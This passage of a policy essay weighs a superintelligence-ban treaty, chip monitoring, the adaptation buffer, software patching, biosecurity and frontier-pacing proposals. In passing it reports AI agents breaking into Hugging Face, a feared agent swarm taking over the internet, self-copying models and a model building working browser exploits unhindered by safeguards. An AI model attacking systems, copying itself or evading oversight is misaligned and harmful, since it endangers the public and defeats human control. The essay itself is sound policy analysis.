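| Target | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | Whistleblowers, spying, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Small projects leave few traces |
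| Known AI developers | Automated review of code, resident auditors, monitoring of work devices | Staff could do the work elsewhere or fool the automated reviewer |
| Registered chips | Checking training code and the requests users send to models | Does not cover hidden chips |
| AI that can do AI research | Preventing its training or theft | Nobody can prove what a model is unable to do, and states can probably steal weights |

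Some of the methods are weak on their own. Lie detectors are unreliable, and signed promises from employees would not stop a competent cheat. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be best at exposing secret projects. American financial regulators offer a precedent for rewarding whistleblowers. They pay 10–30% of the penalties they collect, and have paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

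Another promising approach is for inspectors to look for unfamiliar techniques in the code that developers want to run on registered chips. A secret laboratory might invent a better technique on a small cluster, but if Gundlach and colleagues are right, it would need a large one to get the full benefit. If it tried to use a registered cluster, inspectors could notice the new technique and ask where it came from.

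The biggest problem for a ban is a secret data centre. About half of the improvements in Barnett's earlier study needed no more than eight H100s, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. AI systems that can do research make secret projects harder to detect, because a project that uses them doesn't have to recruit experts whom governments could interview and who might report it.

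Scher guesses that criminalising frontier research would reduce the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most researchers and investors obey the law. This seems plausible for human researchers. But the threat of prison would not deter scientists whose own government ordered them to break the treaty, because that government would protect them from the law.

### Defining the banned system before it exists

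A law against superintelligence has to define something nobody has seen. The treaty defines it as an AI that could destroy humanity, which makes the law's purpose clear, but inspectors can't safely test for that. Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's abilities than its training compute, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training the model. The treaty therefore presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

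The compute used to train a model is a poor guide to its potential for misuse. A specialised tool for designing viruses might need as little compute as the protein model AlphaFold, which took far less than 10^22 operations to train. Under the treaty, anyone could use that much compute to train a model without telling the inspectors. A government worried about biological weapons would need separate rules for such tools.

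American politicians have tried to define the banned system by its abilities. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Their summary of the proposal, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), the bill covers systems that exceed human cognitive ability. The difference matters because only the summary's definition clearly includes human-level AI.

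The bill also bans systems with any of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. These include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to hack into computers. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill's sponsors say today's models can do both. If they are right, the bill would outlaw AI that people already use.

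That objection is strong if the sponsors want to ban only future systems. But a ban that waits until a system is clearly superintelligent would come too late, so any workable definition has to include some systems that are not yet dangerous. The drafters must decide how many useful systems to give up for a margin of safety, however carefully they word the definition.

### If the system is only human-level, or already exists

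Although the treaty targets superintelligence, Scher and colleagues want it to take effect before anyone builds human-level AI that can automate AI research. Such AI could help anyone breaking the treaty find more efficient training methods and so get around the limit on compute.

The treaty lets people run existing models freely, based on a judgment in August 2025 that those models could not contribute much to building superintelligence. That judgment is much less certain now. According to Reason, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

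If a dangerous model already exists, governments have to control inference as well as training. The treaty's registration rule would not achieve this. An unregistered cluster of sixteen H100s has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to run the leading open-weight models, which Barnett puts at about 1,000 gigabytes. At one byte per weight, GLM-5.3 would fit on five H100s. To cover every cluster that could run it, governments would have to find and register sets of five chips, which are much more common and easier to hide than sets of sixteen.

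Inspectors would also have to find out what people were using the model for. AI companies already scan requests for signs of weapons work, but proving to a rival government that this happens on every chip in the country is much harder. Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because nobody can verify that every copy is gone.

For misuse, the treaty would therefore work more like a freeze than a ban. An extortionist could keep using GLM-5.3, and the consultant's surveillance platform in Mali would keep running. The treaty could stop developers from training a model that reliably guides a novice through making a virus, if no such model exists yet. It would also give software owners time to fix the flaws that existing models can find, while no new models are finding harder ones.

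### Which failures governments could reverse

Barnett lists 15 developments that could make a ban like this harder or impossible, and judges whether governments could reverse each one.

| Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Someone learns to defeat the monitoring of chips | Existing chips spread too widely to track | Algorithms keep improving |
| AI companies gain political influence | New chip production becomes too hard to track | A new kind of AI needs much less compute |
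| States refuse inspection | Developers learn to train across many small sites | Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model |
| States won't punish violations | Limits on research fail | Someone releases or steals its weights |
| | Society comes to depend on AI | Someone releases a model that can sustain and copy itself |
| | More countries become important in AI, or the United States and China go to war | |

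The developments that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse involve knowledge or software, which people can copy. Most of those he considers reversible depend on government decisions, which can change. For example, the United States and China might agree to accept inspectors after a disaster, but people would still know about any better training method that had already been discovered.

One failure can also cause another. If inspectors can't trust chip monitoring, their inspections need to be more intrusive, which gives states more reason to refuse them.

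Barnett concludes that governments should act early because nobody knows where the points of no return are. This argument is sound for preparations that cost little and that governments could later abandon. It is weaker for the ban itself, which could also do lasting damage. For instance, a government might use the monitoring to entrench its own power, and nobody knows when that would become irreversible.

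### Enforcement by sanctions, sabotage and force

Countries would normally respond to a violation with trade restrictions, asset freezes, travel bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, the treaty would allow any member with credible evidence to sabotage a project, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. The attacker would have to publish its reasons, try to limit harm to civilians and stop once the danger was over. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

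Scher and colleagues include this openly because they think a clear threat is more likely to deter violations. They want force to be a last resort, but they give members wide freedom to use it. The council reviews an attack only after it happens and must decide unanimously, so it could not condemn an American or Chinese attack without the attacker's vote. The treaty bases the right to attack early on self-defence, but international lawyers disagree about whether a state may use force before an armed attack is imminent.

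Whether threats deter a government depends on what it expects to gain. Suppose a government would gain *G* from building the system and lose *L* if others found and stopped the project in time, which they do with probability *d*. Cheating is worthwhile if

(1 − *d*)*G* > *dL*

or, equivalently, if *d* is less than *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the gain is nine times the loss, the others need at least a 90% chance of stopping the project. Sanctions are therefore a weak deterrent against a government that expects AI to give it lasting military superiority.

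A government has no reason to cheat if it believes the system would destroy its own country too, since *G* is then negative. Katja Grace makes a similar argument about arms races. Barnett makes the related point that leaders worried enough to stop their own AI development would probably be willing to enforce a ban on others. But a government that wanted human-level AI for spying would still have a reason to cheat, even if it fully understood the harm.

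In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a kind of deterrence that requires no treaty. They argue that if a country sees a rival trying to dominate the world through AI, it will sabotage the attempt, beginning with spying and covert interference and going as far as attacks on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side starts a nuclear war because both would be destroyed. They want governments to make the threat more stable by agreeing on how such conflicts would escalate and by building data centres far from cities.

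The proposal is attractive because rivals don't have to trust each other, and a government that expects sabotage may prefer to negotiate. But the comparison with nuclear weapons is weak. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, while a country has to guess when a rival's AI project is about to become dangerous. A wrong guess may start a needless war with a nuclear power. The threat of sabotage also encourages governments to hide their data centres or put them underground, which would make a later treaty harder to verify. And destroying a data centre may delay a project by only a few months if copies of the model and the researchers' knowledge survive elsewhere.

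Mutual sabotage would do even less about ordinary misuse. No government is likely to risk a war because criminals in another country are using a model for fraud. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on other measures to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, mainly tracking chips and protecting weights, and these resemble parts of the treaty.

### Surveillance and the vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the best-known argument that some technologies might require much more control than any treaty has imposed so far. It compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from sand in a microwave oven, a few malicious people could destroy many cities.

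Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic" condition. He calls the world semi-anarchic because police can't reliably prevent crimes that nearly everyone condemns, no authority can make states solve their common problems, and people have a wide range of motives, including destructive ones.

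He considers four ways to make such a world stable:

- Restrict the development of dangerous technology.
- Change people's motives, so that very few want to cause destruction.
- Make policing so effective that it can stop almost anyone in time.
- Create global governance strong enough to stop states from harming one another.

The treaty mainly attempts to restrict technology, and needs some global governance to enforce the restrictions. Bostrom doubts that people could stop technology in general, but thinks they could slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. He doesn't expect changing people's motives to be enough, because some technologies could cause a catastrophe if even one person misused them. This leaves policing and global governance as the most general solutions, and also the most frightening.

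To show what sufficient policing might involve, he imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones. Software would analyse the recordings and alert officers to suspicious behaviour. He doesn't recommend building the system. A tyrant could use it to crush all opposition, and a world government could become a tyranny that nobody could escape or overthrow. He thinks the world should weigh these dangers against that of a black ball, and he doesn't claim to know that the urn contains one.

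Max More thought that enforcing relinquishment would lead to this kind of dystopia. Scher and colleagues reply that their treaty would mostly monitor large collections of specialised chips, which ordinary people don't own. Governments already inspect nuclear plants and control exports without watching everyone's home. For most people, the treaty would be much less intrusive than Bostrom's device. But it would affect thousands of AI researchers, who might have to accept interviews, monitored computers and government tracking of their jobs.

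Scher and colleagues admit that this reply depends on research slowing down. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They don't know whether anyone could monitor those computers, and they think doing so would be wrong.

The table gives a rough idea of when this might happen, assuming that a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations to train today, that chips don't improve, and that a gaming graphics card is a fifth as fast as an H100. It doesn't account for memory limits, which would delay the last two columns.

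| Algorithmic progress | Training falls below the treaty's upper limit | 16 H100s can train the model in a year | One gaming card can train it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times a year | 2 years | 2.3 years | 4.2 years |
| 3 times a year | 4.2 years | 4.8 years | 8.8 years |
| 3 times a year, slowed to a tenth of that pace | 42 years | 48 years | 88 years |

The last row shows what would happen if restrictions reduced research to 10% of its current level, the top of Scher's range, and progress slowed in proportion. The treaty could then last for decades without monitoring home computers. If the limits on research failed, governments would have to choose in less than ten years between giving up the ban and monitoring everyone. The reply would fail sooner if somebody released a dangerous model that a small cluster could run, because people would no longer have to train one.

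### Weighing the price

Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would have major drawbacks. People would lose the benefits of better AI, investors would lose money, inspectors might leak secrets, and the United States would give up its lead. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable, so almost any alternative is better.

That argument doesn't automatically apply to misuse, which would usually kill far fewer people than extinction would. Suppose better AI would save two million lives a year and a ban delayed it for 20 years. The delay would then lead to 40 million deaths that AI could have prevented. To offset those deaths, the ban would have to reduce the chance of a man-made pandemic that would kill 100 million people by 40 percentage points, whereas a reduction of half a percentage point would be enough if the threat were the extinction of all eight billion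 people.

The example uses invented numbers and leaves out future generations, the economic benefits of AI, and more ordinary harm such as fraud. The treaty would also do less harm than the example suggests if its exceptions for medicine worked well, since some of the two million people would be saved anyway. Still, to justify a ban, someone who expects AI to remain under human control must either think the danger from misuse is very high or find a less harmful ban.

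A ban could also change who has power. Scher and colleagues point out that without one, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence, with little public oversight. They think the treaty is less likely to lead to tyranny. This is a good argument if superintelligence is possible soon. It is less persuasive for human-level AI, because human-level AI would give its owners a much smaller advantage and the treaty would still give two governments a veto over how everyone else develops AI.

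### Proposals to ban superintelligence in late 2026

Support for a ban has grown, though mostly because people fear losing control of AI. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in the United States and the United Kingdom. The Sanders and Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence writes safety rules. Some violations could lead to 20 years in prison. The bill would also direct the United States to seek agreements that prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

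Employees of several leading AI companies support the bill, but Fortune reported that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against AI that repeatedly designs better AI, and thought some Republicans might support it.

The bill would also forbid people to possess a system with any of the precursor traits. This ban would seem to apply to anyone who had downloaded an open-weight model that can break into computers. The bill therefore covers existing models, which the treaty does not cover, but to enforce the ban the police would have to find copies on private drives.

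In the UK, more than 70 members of Parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

World leaders discussed the race to superintelligence at the UN in September. In its response, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but said that the situation also required practical solutions (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*). Technology chief executives were urging the UN to act as well (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

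Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Barnett's table supports acting early, since a warning from a stolen or published model would come after the weights had spread.

Governments might be able to enforce a ban on large training runs today, because each run still needs thousands of chips from a handful of factories. Critics such as Amodei consider a halt infeasible, which is true of a ban on running models that people have already downloaded and may become true of a ban on training if costs keep falling. For now, a greater obstacle than enforcement is that the United States and China would both have to want a ban.

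Governments can prepare for a ban before settling that question. Barnett recommends that they record where AI chips are, fit new ones with devices that report their location, and encourage small buyers to rent chips in large data centres instead of owning them. These steps would not stop anyone from building human-level AI, but without them governments might be unable to enforce a ban they later agreed on.

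## How to defend against systems that others have built

If a ban on dangerous AI fails or comes too late, people can still reduce the harm by making the AI's targets harder to damage. A bank can repair its software before thieves get a model that could break into it, and a hospital can store masks before an epidemic starts. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) calls this adaptation and recommends it alongside limits on what AI can do.

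### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that adaptation should come first. She accepts that AI could make it much easier to attack a power grid or release a new virus, that some people will try, and that present defences can't reliably stop them. But she rejects the usual conclusion that governments must keep models with these abilities away from dangerous people indefinitely.

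Her reason is that any fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper to reach. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would start by monitoring enrichment plants and end up monitoring anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that although uranium is a bottleneck, controlling nuclear weapons has still taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

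Toner would rather use the delay between frontier models and widely available ones to prepare. During this limited time, which she calls an adaptation buffer, people know what attackers will soon be able to do. In cybersecurity, the delay is currently about four to seven months.

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay releasing the weights of their newest models, which she supports. Forecasters can identify a dangerous ability before any model has it, so that preparations can start earlier. In early 2025, for example, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. She concluded that the buffer for that danger had already begun.

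Toner doesn't promise that this will work. If AI advances very quickly, several new threats may arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, and she is pessimistic about society's chances in that case. Someone might also discover a technique that turns models people already have into much better hackers, leaving defenders almost no time to prepare. She is even less hopeful about loss of control, because people have long dealt with criminals who get better tools, but have never faced machines more capable than themselves.

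### Detect, inform, mend and deploy

Using the buffer takes four steps. Someone has to detect the danger, inform the people who can do something about it, mend the weakness, and deploy the remedy everywhere it is needed. For any one weakness the delays add up, so the remedy arrives in time only if

*t*(detect) + *t*(inform) + *t*(mend) + *t*(deploy) < *B*

where *B* is the length of the buffer. Suppose *B* is 150 days and the steps take 30, 15, 45 and 90 days. The total is 180, so attackers have a month in which the weakness is still open. Halving the time it takes to write a fix would save only about 22 days. Halving the time it takes to install it would save 45 and close the gap.

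In October 2026, a flaw in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, tested all four steps. An attacker could use it to take over the computer that runs a website. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the flaw was 14 years old and that someone had noticed it in 2024 but thought it unimportant. Detection came late because nobody recognised the danger until several researchers found the flaw again with an OpenAI model.

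PHP's developers then had to warn defenders without alerting attackers. They planned to release the fix on 21 October and keep the details secret until then. But when the security executive Dan Lorenc's team heard that something was coming in PHP, they asked a frontier model to look for serious flaws in it and found the same one that night. An attacker with a similar hint could have done the same. Lorenc later broke the agreed silence by shipping the fix more than six hours early. Amazon reported attacks starting on 17 October, four days before the planned disclosure. Some operators took their websites offline while they waited.

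Repairs are slow when there are more software flaws than the people fixing them can handle. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that the number of software flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed a record 622 in a single monthly update in July, and Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors.

AI can also help to write the fixes. The Internet Archive was running old versions of PHP, so its staff used Claude to write patches, tested them with simulated attacks, and had the site back within about a day. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2025) had suggested that organisations might one day find and repair flaws in the software they buy without waiting for its maker. A customer who does this risks breaking something, and the maker may refuse to help.

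Deploying a patch is often the slowest step in fixing a flaw. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes that most attacks use known flaws that companies haven't yet patched. Their staff have to test each patch in case it crashes the system, and many patches require switching the system off. Skipping the tests is risky too. In November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration within about a week, which Hendrix and Faler take as a sign that hurried patches are breaking things.

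People who work on the problem disagree about whether it will get worse. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, sees signs that the surge of AI-prompted patches has peaked. Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, expects a much larger surge within months and thinks there won't be time to patch critical infrastructure. Both could be right, because Linux has thousands of skilled contributors, while a small water company may depend on old equipment that hardly anyone maintains.

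### Why software can favour the defender

The offence-defence balance describes whether an advance helps attackers more than defenders. It varies between fields, depending on who can act first, how quickly protection reaches everyone, and how many times an attacker has to succeed.

Software gives defenders some large advantages. A program's owner can search it for flaws before releasing it, and can copy a fix to millions of computers with little effort. If the owner searches first, with a model as good as an intruder's, the owner will already have fixed much of what the intruder would have found.

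Anthropic tried to give defenders this head start with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company gave the model to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing instead of selling it to everyone. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. However, many users may not have installed the fixes for these flaws before the head start ended.

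Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox's developers used an early version of Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws, all of which they fixed in Firefox 150. An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. Bobby Holley, Firefox's technology chief, wrote, "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

A program's owner has to search for flaws very thoroughly to keep attackers out. Suppose a program has 300 flaws and an attacker's model has a 50% chance of finding each one. If the owner fixes 90% of them, 30 remain, and the attacker is practically certain to find at least one. Even if only three remain, the chance is 87.5%. Adding layers of protection improves the owner's odds. If an attacker has to get through three independent layers and has a 50% chance at each, the chance of a complete break-in is 12.5%.

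Fixes can help attackers, who can study a published fix to learn what was wrong. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and it built working attacks from eight of them. It also built working attacks from eight of 21 fixes for the core of Windows, although Microsoft doesn't publish the code. The slowest Windows attack took under six hours to build, according to Axios.

Less than five months later, a free model could do similar work. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 for Epoch AI on fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The model produced a working attack on each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack could have stolen files and saved passwords from a person who merely visited a malicious web page, and cost about $1,000 in compute.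 The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12.

The results look less alarming in some respects. The experiment cost more than $100,000 including preparation, which a beginner would be unlikely to spend. Ament and colleagues spent about $100,000 on similar attacks on Google's Chrome, which failed, though they warn that a better model might succeed. Attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also relied on an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. However, no provider's safeguards interrupted the work at any point.

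Ament and colleagues' experiment undercuts Holley's optimism, though they make no claim about the overall balance between attackers and defenders. A free model broke Firefox six months after its developers fixed 271 flaws. The main lesson is that developers should ship fixes quickly. For developers who publish fixes at random times and ship them in a weekly update, the table gives the average time an attack works before the update ships, and how much a daily update would shorten that time.

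| Time needed to build an attack | Average exposure, weekly updates | Average exposure, daily updates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | None | None |
| 2 days | 1.8 days | None |
| 12 hours | 3 days | 3 hours |

Weekly updates were fast enough when an expert needed weeks to build an attack. Firefox and Chrome both update weekly now, but Ament and colleagues doubt that this is still fast enough. They also recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship. This works less well for software developed in public, and AI is getting better at identifying fixes by examining finished programs.

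### Why biology can favour the attacker

Vaccines take much longer to deploy than software patches. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of getting the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but US regulators did not authorise it until December. By then the virus had killed more than 1.5 million people. Testing the vaccine on volunteers and building up production caused most of the delay, and AI would speed up these steps much less than it speeds up design.

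Laboratory work slows attackers too, and the evidence suggests it still stops most novices. But an attacker needs to succeed only once, because a contagious virus then spreads by itself. Defenders have to make billions of doses and persuade people to take them. Mistakes also set defenders back more, because a vaccine that harms healthy people will put others off the next one. Medical defenses may therefore remain slower than attacks even if both sides have equally good AI.

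The most useful biological defences don't depend on knowing the virus in advance or on controlling AI models. For example, companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* points out that nobody can detect the misuse of a model running on the user's own computer, but a buyer who gets advice from such a model still has to order the DNA.

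Screening fails if even one capable supplier doesn't do it, since a buyer who expects to fail the check can use that supplier. Toner recommends rules like those in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which directed agencies to require federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen. Screening software also needs updating. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft scientists reported that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening programs often missed them. Before publishing, the team privately warned the programs' makers and helped improve the programs, which then caught most of the redesigns, but not all.

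If a dangerous virus gets out, early detection helps a great deal because infections multiply. If infections double every five days, officials who notice the outbreak 30 days sooner face 1/64 as many. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar viruses in sewage or in samples from hospital patients, but they need to run these tests all the time, including in the many years when they find nothing.

Stockpiles help in the months before a vaccine is ready. Let *R* be the number of people each infected person goes on to infect. If masks and other measures block a fraction *e* of transmission, the number falls to *R*(1 − *e*), and the outbreak shrinks once

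*e* > 1 − 1/*R*

For *R* = 3, the measures have to block more than two-thirds of transmission to stop the outbreak. If they block only half, *R* falls to 1.5, and the outbreak slows but continues. Good masks for nurses, power workers and food suppliers would at least keep essential services going. Toner also suggests investing in drugs and vaccines that work against many viruses, and in factories that can switch quickly to making a new one.

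These preparations take years, but lately a new ability has stayed limited to the most advanced models for only a few months. Governments that wait until a model can guide someone through making a virus will therefore start too late. They risk little by starting now, since the same preparations protect against natural pandemics.

### Whether good AI is needed to stop bad AI

Some people argue that only AI can keep up with AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) proposes systems that learn what normal activity looks like and respond to anything unusual, such as a fraudulent payment or a malicious DNA design, before a person knows something is wrong. It compares them to an immune system. Amodei writes that AI systems are likely to be "among our best tools" for defending against AI that people build carelessly or use maliciously. OpenAI's *Built for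 broad benefit* adds that spreading AI's power widely would let more people help build defences.

The claim is right about some tasks. No human team could have found 271 flaws in Firefox as quickly, and the Internet Archive needed Claude's help at short notice. But an automatic defence can do damage. If a hospital's network handles ten million events a day and a detector wrongly flags one in a thousand, it raises 10,000 false alarms a day. A system that responds to alarms by itself might cut off equipment that doctors are using.

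Many good defences, such as masks, backups and suppliers checking their customers, don't need AI. Defenders who do use AI don't always need a frontier model. Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 when OpenAI's agents broke in.

The weak point in the argument is that a defender's AI can also be used for attack. A model that finds security flaws for Mozilla can find them for a thief, and once it exists, an insider can leak it, a spy can steal it or a rival can distil it. If nobody else was going to build such a model, the defender has created the danger it wanted to prevent.

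Whether building is worthwhile depends on three quantities. Let *q* be the probability that someone else builds the system anyway and attackers get it. Let *l* be the probability that, if nobody else does, attackers get a copy of the defender's version. And let *r* be the share of the harm that remains when defenders have the system too. Building it lowers the expected harm from misuse only if

*r*(*q* + (1 − *q*)*l*) < *q*

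The table shows how large *q* has to be.

| Harm that remains with AI defence | 20% chance of a leak or copy | 80% chance of a leak or copy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 44% |
| 90% | 64% | 88% |

If AI halves the harm and the developer guards its model well, building the system makes sense even when others probably won't. If AI prevents only a tenth of the harm, as it might in a pandemic, building it makes sense only when others very likely will. These numbers are invented, and the comparison leaves out both the system's other benefits and the possibility that a developer that builds first may bring the danger forward by years.

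The best reply is that the leading developer discovers the danger first and can warn everyone else. Anthropic learned in spring what Mythos Preview could do, told software makers, and gave them access to the model. If Z.ai had built such a model first and published the weights immediately, criminals and defenders would have gained access on the same day.

The reply assumes that the leader looks for dangerous abilities, reports what it finds and shares the benefit before others catch up. But the search can itself cause harm, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face attack. Rivals also learn from a warning what is possible, and a head start works only once for each new ability. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026), who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, expects software flaws to be the first of many such emergencies. He thinks each new dual-use ability will start its own race to put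 it to good use before criminals misuse it, and that these races will overlap.

### Building more slowly

Slower progress would give defenders more time between emergencies, and support for it has grown inside the companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. It said that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

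Anthropic's chief executive followed in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of badly behaved agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thinks an extra year or two, spent on safety research, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

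1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise get in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

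Amodei wants training to continue under these limits. In November he turned parts of the plan into principles for a law, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself.

The plan is mainly about loss of control. Its second step covers only democracies, so it could make misuse harder to prepare for unless the third step also succeeds or companies keep their new models restricted for longer. An adaptation buffer ends when followers catch up, so slowing only the leader can shorten it. Suppose an American company would reach a dangerous ability in January and a Chinese open-weight developer in July. If the American company waits until April and the Chinese developer doesn't, the buffer shrinks from six months to three. If the Chinese developer depends on copying American models, it will be delayed too and the buffer remains.

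On 30 November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in their proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

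They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the word that actually comes next at position *i*, its perplexity over *n* words is

exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one-tenth would score 10, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Perplexity is simple to calculate, but it is a poor guide to a model's potential for misuse, because a developer can train a finished model to break into computers without making it any better at predicting ordinary text.

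Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy "way of saying there are no limits". That is a little harsh, since OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September despite a real competitive disadvantage. But if nobody specifies the limit or checks compliance, each company has to judge for itself whether it is complying.

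Other critics think Amodei's plan is much too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, when the only safe course was to stop. After Anthropic announced its 14-day waiting period, he changed the figure to 85 km/h. Over six generations of models, the waits would add up to only 12 weeks. Lifland, who wants a pause and a deal with China, objects that Amodei seems to think a slowdown at home could be enough.

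Other critics ask who would benefit from a slowdown. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that an expensive race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit Anthropic.

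A proposal can be right even if it benefits its author, so the author's motive matters mainly when deciding who enforces it. Amodei compares his outside evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei's call for a law partly answers this objection, and he also opposes protecting companies from lawsuits if they comply with it. Until such a law passes, a company that breaks its promise to slow down risks little more than its reputation.
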